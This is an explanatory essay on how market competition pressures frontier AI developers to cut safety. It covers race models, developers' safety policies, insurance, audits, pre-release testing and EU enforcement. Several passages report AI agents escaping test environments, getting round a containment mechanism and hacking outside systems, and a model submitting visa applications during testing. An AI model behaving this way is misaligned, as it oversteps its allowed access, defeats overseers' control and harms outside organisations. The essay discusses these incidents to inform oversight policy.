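Researchers who study banks have decades of loan records and thousands of failures to work with. Frontier AI has no comparable record, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, they have sold them for just a few years, and none has caused a catastrophe. This section therefore starts with the conditions that let careless firms win in other markets: care costs money now, losses come late or rarely, customers can't tell careful firms from careless ones or don't mind the difference, and someone else bears part of the loss.

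### How well the conditions fit AI

For an AI developer, being careful takes time and computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that a chip used for safety research cannot also train a stronger model or serve customers. Testing also delays sales. If a new model would win $1 billion a month from rivals, three more months of testing would cost $3 billion in lost sales, far more than the testers' pay.

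Investors add to the pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars. Goldman Sachs expects spending on AI to exceed $7 trillion over five years. To earn that money back, developers have to keep customers from switching to rivals, including cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

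Some AI failures are immediately obvious, such as a wrong answer or a deleted file. Developers have no track record on the worst harms they warn about, such as losing control of a model. If disasters are rare, a careless developer, like a careless airline, could go years without one.

A clean record can also make a company less careful. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers with NASA before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers knew that hot gas was eroding the seals in the shuttle's boosters, but each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers treat uneventful releases the same way. However, they chose cases that ended in disaster, so they can't show how often such habits lead to one. They also describe a failure that came to light quickly,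 in which OpenAI agents under evaluation in July 2026 escaped their test environment and broke into another organisation's live systems.

Customers can compare models' answers and prices, but not how carefully developers tested them. Developers publish safety results, but mostly from tests they designed and ran themselves. Outside evaluators could provide better evidence, though Mills reports doubts about their independence because some have close ties to the industry. Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe, because one customer's choice barely changes the risk.

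Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. If a company worth $2 trillion did $20 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most a tenth of that. But that $2 trillion of franchise value gives them far more to protect than the owners of a thinly funded mortgage lender had.

The conditions under which competition pushes out careful firms therefore fit AI much better for rare catastrophes than for everyday errors. Competition could make models more reliable at ordinary work and also make a disaster more likely.

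### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of a disaster that would ruin every developer does not give them all a reason to slow down.

Suppose two companies are ready to release the same advanced system. The first to release it gains 50 if all goes well, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each company loses 100. A company that goes first can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. If it waits and its rival goes first, it can expect −20, so going first is better by 40. If each company would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead, going first is worth −160 and waiting is worth −200, which is still a difference of 40. Both companies would then be better off if neither released the system, but a company that expects its rival to release still does better by going first, because its expected loss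 from a disaster is the same either way.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which companies release a system even though they expect to lose by it. Tan finds that this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

The argument assumes that waiting doesn't make anyone safer. If waiting cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, a company in this example would prefer to wait if it stood to lose more than 400 in a disaster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their models. His point weakens Tan's result, but it also gives any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals a reason to get ahead of them.

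Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Sweet (2026) reports in *Who’ll win AI race?* that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas. If coming second still pays well, companies have less reason to hurry.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies devote more to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

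When more than a certain number of companies compete to build AGI, they keep racing even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. With fewer companies than that, more computing power lets them do more safety work as well as move faster, so limiting their resources could make AGI more dangerous.

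### How much faster a race might go

Gan tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Each of three companies chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time to catch up but makes a company less likely to win a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning instead of 33%. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

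| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
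| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

To see where the gap comes from, add up the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole takeoff period. Under a common rule, one more month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers that total by at least 0.25 percentage points, because the only cost is receiving the profits a month later. A racing company accepts the delay only if it lowers the total by

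Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the cost of waiting a month, κ is how much a month's lead improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures, that is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 points. The company counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the cost of waiting to 0.75. The fear of losing the prize adds the other 7.5.

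If one company alone adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. The University of Chicago account gives a more optimistic prediction, that competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to moving cautiously. In Gan's model, competitors might even speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is modest compared with what every surviving company keeps.

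The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75% risk and the three companies, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that companies use half of it for capability research and 5% for safety, and that the prize is worth half the industry's value. Gan set κ to the value that makes three companies race at the assumed speed. The model calculates the 69 months from these inputs.

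The results depend heavily on the assumed risk at full speed. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If it is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those are general estimates, and the risk in a full-speed race should be higher.

The common rule is also extreme because it nearly stops research for years. The model leaves out the income companies earn from customers along the way and what the public would lose by waiting for better AI. The 12-month limit is a more realistic comparison, and it still lowers the risk from 75% to 47%.

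Gan's model is more about speed than carelessness, since it fixes the share each company spends on safety. When Gan raises that share to 25% for everyone, the companies also spend more on capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. By contrast, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who would read whatever they published.

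### When companies might slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, safety improves at a steady rate, and there is danger only when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety. Companies can race or pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety does. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

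Suppose that racing adds 20 percentage points a year to a company's profit growth if its rival's speed stays the same, but only 10 if the rival races too, because a stronger rival takes some of its business. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is constant once companies get ahead of safety. If that risk is below 10%, racing is worthwhile even when both companies do it, so two companies that start level won't keep pacing. Between 10% and 20%, both would be better off pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race will race as well. Above 20%, slowing down is the better choice even against a rival that always races, so the two companies cannot both keep racing indefinitely.

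In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. That fits the laboratory experiment on AI races, in which players were more likely to take risks after a rival did. Faster progress on safety and more patient owners make pacing easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes it harder for developers to maintain an understanding about pacing. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. If rivals cannot see that progress, a company that breaks the understanding can build a larger lead before they react. Pacing in the middle range may therefore last only if rivals find out about a breach soon enough.

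Fudenberg and Koh's result for high risks seems to contradict Tan's, mainly because Fudenberg and Koh let the leader reduce the danger by slowing down, while Tan assumes that a rival will go ahead anyway. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies know how large the danger is. If one company believes the yearly risk is 25% and the other believes it is 5%, the less worried company will race, and the other has to decide whether to follow.

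### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers' own policies are more direct evidence of pressure than any theoretical model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes the safeguards that a dangerous model needs, but lets OpenAI weaken them if a rival releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

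This clause is a restrained version of Countrywide's strategy of matching any loan a competitor offered. If every developer had one, the least careful developer could lower the others' standards most of the way to its own. The clause is defensible because withholding an ability that anyone can already get elsewhere protects few people, but Tan's companies reason in much the same way when they race.

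Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a clause much like OpenAI's. In 2023, Anthropic had unilaterally promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

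Anthropic's policy change is the closest parallel in AI to a careful lender relaxing its rules to keep up with competitors. But it is evidence only about a written policy, and a company's actual safeguards can be stronger or weaker than its policy requires.

Developers may also be spending less time on tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. That could explain part of the difference, but a more capable model also has more abilities to check.

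Cautious employees have left, too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, and Barkett and colleagues cite other departures by researchers who thought products were taking priority. As with the risk managers at failed banks, we hear more from people who lost such arguments than from those who won.

### What executives said in September 2026

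In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially. Amodei now thought this was not enough, and that developers also had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also called for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Their proposals relied on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. Anthropic promised to act alone on one measure, giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. But Amodei wanted other leading developers and governments to join any limit on the pace of progress. The White House accord that several developers signed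 later that month set no such limit.

So the companies were willing to act alone on a step that barely slowed them, but wanted others to join them on one that could make them lose their lead, as the race models predict. However, an executive who would have moved fast anyway also has a reason to blame competition, and ABC News points out that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time. OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. That may be a real sacrifice, although companies also delay listings for financial reasons.

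Some outside experts expect worse than the executives admit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant predicted that market forces would push firms to release models they privately expected to cause great harm. Checking this prediction would require internal records like those investigators obtained from Countrywide and Washington Mutual.

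### A safety-minded company in the lead

Anthropic's reported success suggests that competition does not reliably hurt careful AI developers. People who left OpenAI founded the company in 2021, and it is known for its safety research. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes it as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a share listing on the way. Karpf is a critic who doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, so he has no obvious reason to flatter the company.

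One explanation is that customers pay for some kinds of care. A business that uses AI to write software or answer customers loses money when the model invents facts or ignores instructions, so research on making models do what people intend can also make them easier to sell. But testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't make it more useful to most customers. Anthropic's success suggests that reliability helps sell models, but it doesn't show that customers would wait longer or pay more for protection against a catastrophe.

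Another explanation is that Anthropic's care has not slowed it much. It has released models about as often as its rivals, and it weakened its promise to pause. Wells Fargo likewise had a reputation for caution at a time when, according to the Justice Department, it was loosening its rules to make more risky loans. Anthropic may still be more careful than its competitors, but someone would have to measure its care separately to tell from its market share whether the market rewards care.

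### Do calls for rules protect the leaders?

Critics of the proposed slowdown suspect that established developers want rules to keep out competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz, who warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. The fixed costs of complying would burden new companies most, as they do small banks. A speed limit could also help the leading developer stay ahead, since its competitors would have to slow down too.

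The race models partly support this suspicion. In Gan's model, the common rule maximises the companies' combined payoff, so they would want it even if they cared nothing for the public. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues in the University of Chicago account that companies may support regulation because it relieves them of pressure to cut safety to keep up. Both the critics' view and the models predict that leading companies will ask for rules, so the fact that they do cannot settle which is right.

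Support from a company that is behind is slightly better evidence, because that company has less to gain from a rule that preserves the current order. Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, and Karpf considers Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. But all three men's companies are incumbents, so they could still share an interest in keeping start-ups out.

A rule could both reduce danger and protect incumbents. How much it protects them depends partly on whether it restricts the most powerful models, which the leaders build, or mainly adds paperwork that smaller companies cannot afford. The finding that fewer competitors make the race safer deserves particular caution, because it would suit the incumbents and holds only when the prize for being first is large.

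### Whether care has cost a developer customers

Anthropic is the best candidate for a frontier AI developer that lost business by being careful. In spring 2022 it trained the first version of its model Claude but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known name in AI, while Claude reached the public only in 2023. Anthropic may have given up a large part of the consumer market by waiting, but nobody knows whether an early Claude would have been as popular, or whether such a young company could have served that many users.

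Even if Anthropic lost customers because of the delay, it later caught up. No developer has clearly suffered a lasting loss of market share because it was careful. As in the mortgage boom, there is better evidence that companies relax their standards to keep up with rivals than that careful ones lose business. So far, investors have been willing to fund developers that lose money, which lets a company survive a cautious decision that reduces its sales. A developer that had to fund its next model from its own profits would find the same decision much harder to afford.

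## Which remedies carry over to frontier AI developers

Remedies from banking, auditing or transport might relieve the pressure on AI developers to keep up with less careful rivals, but only if the conditions that made those remedies work also exist in AI.

### What the remedies relied on

The remedies that worked elsewhere relied on four conditions. Someone could measure how careful a firm was. Failures, or at least near misses, happened often enough to show whether those measurements predicted them. The remedy covered the competitors that customers could switch to. And a careless firm faced consequences before it caused a disaster.

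| Remedy | What someone could measure | How often things went wrong | Which firms it covered | What carelessness cost before a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements | Owners' money per $100 of assets | Some loans default every year | Banks, but not other lenders | Freedom to grow and pay dividends |
| Re-checked audits in Gujarat | Pollution at the factory | Most factories broke the limit for airborne particles | Every factory under the new system | Part of the auditor's pay |
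| Safety rules for commuter airlines | Maintenance, training and equipment | Often enough to compare airlines' death rates | Every American commuter airline | Permission to fly |
| Port inspection | Defects on board | About one inspection in ten led to a detention around 2000 | Ships that called at the ports | Days of lost hire |

AI meets the second condition better than its lack of a catastrophe suggests, because developers have had several near misses. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another organisation's systems. An Anthropic model under test also submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The visa incident prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, the Trump administration's AI task force, which told developers to report such behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force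 starts work with a 120-day clock*). But a developer that reports every failure will look more dangerous than one that hides them, so reports will be reliable only if someone can check them.

Care is harder to measure at an AI developer than at a bank. A bank examiner can add up a bank's capital. An AI evaluator can test a model and find out how much computing power was used to train it, but cannot convert either finding into a probability of disaster.

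### Liability and insurance

For AI, the nearest equivalent to a capital requirement is legal liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Liability has less effect on a company too poor to pay (a "judgment-proof" company). Compulsory insurance could guarantee that there is money to cover the harm and give the insurer a reason to inspect the company.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurance would make AI developers safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the answer, though he says the company did not fund the research. Insurance can make a company more careless, because someone else pays for its mistakes. It reduces harm only if the insurer prevents more losses than the cover encourages. An insurer can charge risky customers more, inspect them, leave them to bear part of each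 loss or refuse to cover them. But insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged box-ticking.

Trout tested whether developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, and thought Anthropic might raise the money if investors did not panic.

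Those figures date from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion. By late September 2026, Anthropic was planning a share sale that could value it at over $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A $20 billion bill would be less than 2% of either valuation. But a valuation isn't cash, and it could collapse after the kind of disaster that led to the bill.

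Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the main problem. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident, and doubts that their chief executives would behave much differently. He thinks the bigger problems are the race for market share and rivals' ability to copy safety research without funding it.

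Capital requirements do not carry over well to frontier AI developers. They suit firms whose owners have little to lose, and no realistic amount of capital would cover the worst catastrophes.

Insurance premiums alone would not give developers much reason to test more, either. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage, and buys cover for the first $20 billion. A fair premium is $200 million a year. If extra testing halves the risk, the developer saves $100 million a year. But if each month's delay costs it $1 billion in sales, a year's saving covers only about three days of extra testing.

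An insurer would have far more influence if a developer could not legally operate without cover. Trout proposes requiring cover for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies largely leave out. Those policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and more insurers are now excluding AI risks. He wants one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, to cover the few leading developers. The law would also bar a developer from setting up its own insurer.

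A single insurer for AI developers could be strict without losing customers to a more lenient insurer, just as the sole operator in a Chilean inspection market could. It could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund because its rivals would benefit. The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement, in which a mutual insurer uses peer inspectors' grades to set premiums.

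However, the insurer would have little evidence for setting prices. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and a developer with three times the risk still has a 74% chance. The insurer could not tell the two apart from their claims, so it would need to inspect the companies or rely on someone who did. A mutual owned by the leading developers might also be lenient with its owners and demanding towards newcomers.

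Companies cannot insure against human extinction, as Trout accepts, because nobody would be left to file a claim. He suggests that the government could still charge developers a premium for such risks, which would work like a tax. He also expects measures that prevent smaller catastrophes to make the largest ones less likely. Insurance could carry over to AI with a legal mandate and a single strict insurer, but it probably will not if left to the market. Trout does not expect such an insurer to form without government action.

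### Auditors that the developers hire

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team to run those controls, an outside auditor to verify that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

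Several of these practices already existed at the companies. OpenAI had a mechanism to keep models off the internet during testing, but the model behind the July break-in got around it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. Washington Mutual also had a risk department, so a new safety team will help only if executives act on its findings.

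President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

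Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for leaving open who is qualified to be an auditor and what counts as independent. A developer could keep its promise by hiring a demanding auditor, or by paying a firm to review controls that the firm itself had helped design. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both pieces come from people in the auditing business, who would gain from rules that favoured established firms, but their warning fits what happened to audit prices in Gujarat.

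*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed alternative. It would give auditors access to confidential material, including the inside of a model, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models.

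Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors have more access and examine more of the company, and the paper recommends this level as the next goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to perform an audit at the third or fourth level. If that is right, an auditor hired this December cannot promise to catch a developer that sets out to mislead it.

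| | Gujarat's new system | White House accord | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer | Undecided, but standard terms would stop developers shopping for leniency |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer | Undecided, but they want alternatives to payment by the developer |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineering colleges | Nobody outside the company | A non-profit body whose standards the government approves |
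| Penalty for poor work | Lower pay | None | Loss of accreditation |

The body in the last column would resemble the PCAOB, which inspects company auditors. The proposal is weakest on who chooses and pays the auditor, although evidence from Chile and from laboratory audits suggests that who chooses matters most. A public body could instead assign each developer an auditor for a few years and pay the auditor from a levy on all developers. Pure random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, since few organisations can do the work and each would need time to learn a developer's systems. Moving auditors between rivals would also spread trade secrets, though auditors could be restricted to viewing the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

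Re-checking is easier to arrange. A second team could repeat a sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model. It would have to work quickly, because developers change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want those conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

So auditing can carry over, but not in the accord's form, which leaves developers with the same power factories had under Gujarat's old system. Even honest audits would not slow a race on their own, as Gan found, because a developer that passes still gains by finishing first.

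### Tests before release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. His company, Anthropic, had previously campaigned mainly for laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It feared that detailed rules written too early would impose paperwork and miss the real dangers. Amodei argued that models' hacking abilities had now made the dangers clear enough for binding rules.

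Under the proposal, developers would have to let a qualified outsider test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable.

One important advantage of mandatory testing for AI is that a careful company would no longer lose sales to a rival that skipped the tests, because every developer above the threshold would have to take them. The 1978 safety rules gave careful commuter airlines similar protection.

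But the FAA can compare a new aircraft with decades of accident records, and AI evaluators have no similar records. Suppose they test 20 models, two of which are dangerous. If the tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, they will flag between three and four models on average, more than half of them safe. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would soon face pressure to relax the tests, while one that waited until it was certain would let most of the dangerous models through.

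Computing power is easy to measure, but a developer that finds a more efficient way to train can stay below a threshold based on it and still build a model as dangerous as those above. Regulators would have to lower the threshold as training methods improve, or also test models below it that perform as well as those above it.

Amodei leaves open whether a government agency or private organisations would carry out the tests. The government would have to authorise and inspect any private testers. But if developers could choose among them, testers would compete for customers as New York's garages do, and those most likely to pass a model would get the most work. An agency could avoid this competition, but it would have to hire experts whom AI companies can pay far more. It might come to depend on developers' staff, as the FAA depends on Boeing's.

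The US government's testing is much weaker than this. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system under which developers would let the government examine models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The government gained no power to approve or block a release, and taking part is voluntary (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*), so a developer in a hurry can decline.

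Officials reviewed the testing framework with leading companies in August but would not publish it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers objected. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to answer them, much as banks could exploit a published stress test. But officials could publish what they test for and what counts as a pass without revealing the questions. Without that information, customers can't tell which developers did well, so a careful developer gains no reputation from taking part.

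OpenAI published a plan for federal rules on June 2, the same week that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft bill, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Amodei's proposal would carry over what seems to have mattered most in aviation regulation, a minimum standard that no competitor can avoid. It would need testers whom developers do not choose, and a threshold that keeps up with progress.

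### The European Union's control of its market

The European Union has enforcement powers over AI providers that the US federal government does not yet have. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

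These powers resemble port inspection, because an AI developer can have its headquarters anywhere but still wants European customers. The Commission can therefore set terms for American and Chinese companies without their governments' help.

The power to restrict sales matters more than the fine. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly sales, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. If a new model wins $1 billion a month from rivals, the developer could earn that back by releasing it six weeks early. But if Europe provides a fifth of the developer's sales, being barred from selling there for a year would cost it $10 billion in sales.

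A penalty that large may be difficult to use. When inspectors detain a ship, its owner loses a few days' hire and other ships carry the cargo. Blocking a widely used model would disrupt every European business that relied on it, so the Commission might hesitate, as American prosecutors might now hesitate to close one of the four largest audit firms. Smaller steps would be more credible. For example, the Commission could bar new versions until the developer fixes a fault, but let existing customers keep using the old one.

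Developers could also go elsewhere, as the owners of bad ships did. A company might release a model in America and keep it out of Europe for months. Keeping it out protects Europeans from faulty products, but not from a catastrophe that starts in another country and spreads.

The first real test may come soon, because the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission can act against a model on sale but not against the same model while its developer is testing it, which is when the hacking occurred.

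Control of market access is the remedy that carries over with the fewest changes, at least for models that companies sell.

### Agreements to slow down

Developers could also agree among themselves to be more careful, as the owners of nuclear plants did after Three Mile Island. Unlike AI developers, though, those owners did not compete with each other for customers, and they had a powerful federal regulator behind them.

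They also face antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work does not have to wait for one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage safety talks with competitors.

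The worry behind antitrust law is legitimate. Customers lose little if companies agree to run the same biological-weapons test before each release, but an agreement to release only one new model a year restricts what customers can buy, as a price-fixing cartel does when it limits output. A real safety agreement might need to limit releases, and a court could not easily tell it from a cartel using safety as an excuse. American antitrust authorities saw the accountants' old ban on competitive bidding as cartel behavior of this kind.

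Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports. It is less likely to reassure companies that want to agree to limit their pace, since it wouldn't stop customers from suing. A limit imposed by law would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

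Secrecy would undermine an agreement on pace, so the companies would also need a way to catch cheats. Auditors with access to records of computing power, as Brundage and colleagues propose, could report a breach without revealing how a rival's model works. Such audits would not slow a race by themselves, but they could make it possible to enforce a limit that did.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to develop safety standards, but they have not agreed to limit their pace. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". Self-policing like the nuclear industry's fails the test for now, because a company that ignores its peers has no regulator to fear and may win their customers.

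### Foreign developers, downloadable models and internal use

Any of these remedies could push risky work to places it does not cover, as the leveraged lending guidance moved loans from banks to other lenders. The most common objection is foreign competition. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

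Those gaps limit how long one country's rules can delay a release before customers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. If American tests delay each release by one month and Chinese developers keep their pace, a three-month lead shrinks to two months. A six-month delay would put American models three months behind. The objection is therefore much weaker against a month of testing than against a long pause. A long pause would need China's agreement, unless Chinese developers depend so heavily on following American releases that they slow down too.

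A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Penalties after release would come too late for downloadable models, so tests have to happen before the developer publishes them. Restricting market access gives a government only partial control, because it can stop companies from selling services based on a foreign model but cannot easily stop a criminal from running a private copy.

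The largest gap in these remedies may be developers' own use of unreleased models. If a rule delays only a model's release, the company can still use the model privately to write code and run experiments, so it keeps racing and loses less by waiting.

Brundage and colleagues would cover internal use by auditing the whole company. Amodei's proposal includes tests for automated AI research, a danger that arises mostly inside the company, but the government's main power under it is to stop a release. To address internal use as well, lawmakers could require the tests before a developer gives a new model broad access to its own systems. Auditors would need access to the company's records to find out when that happened.
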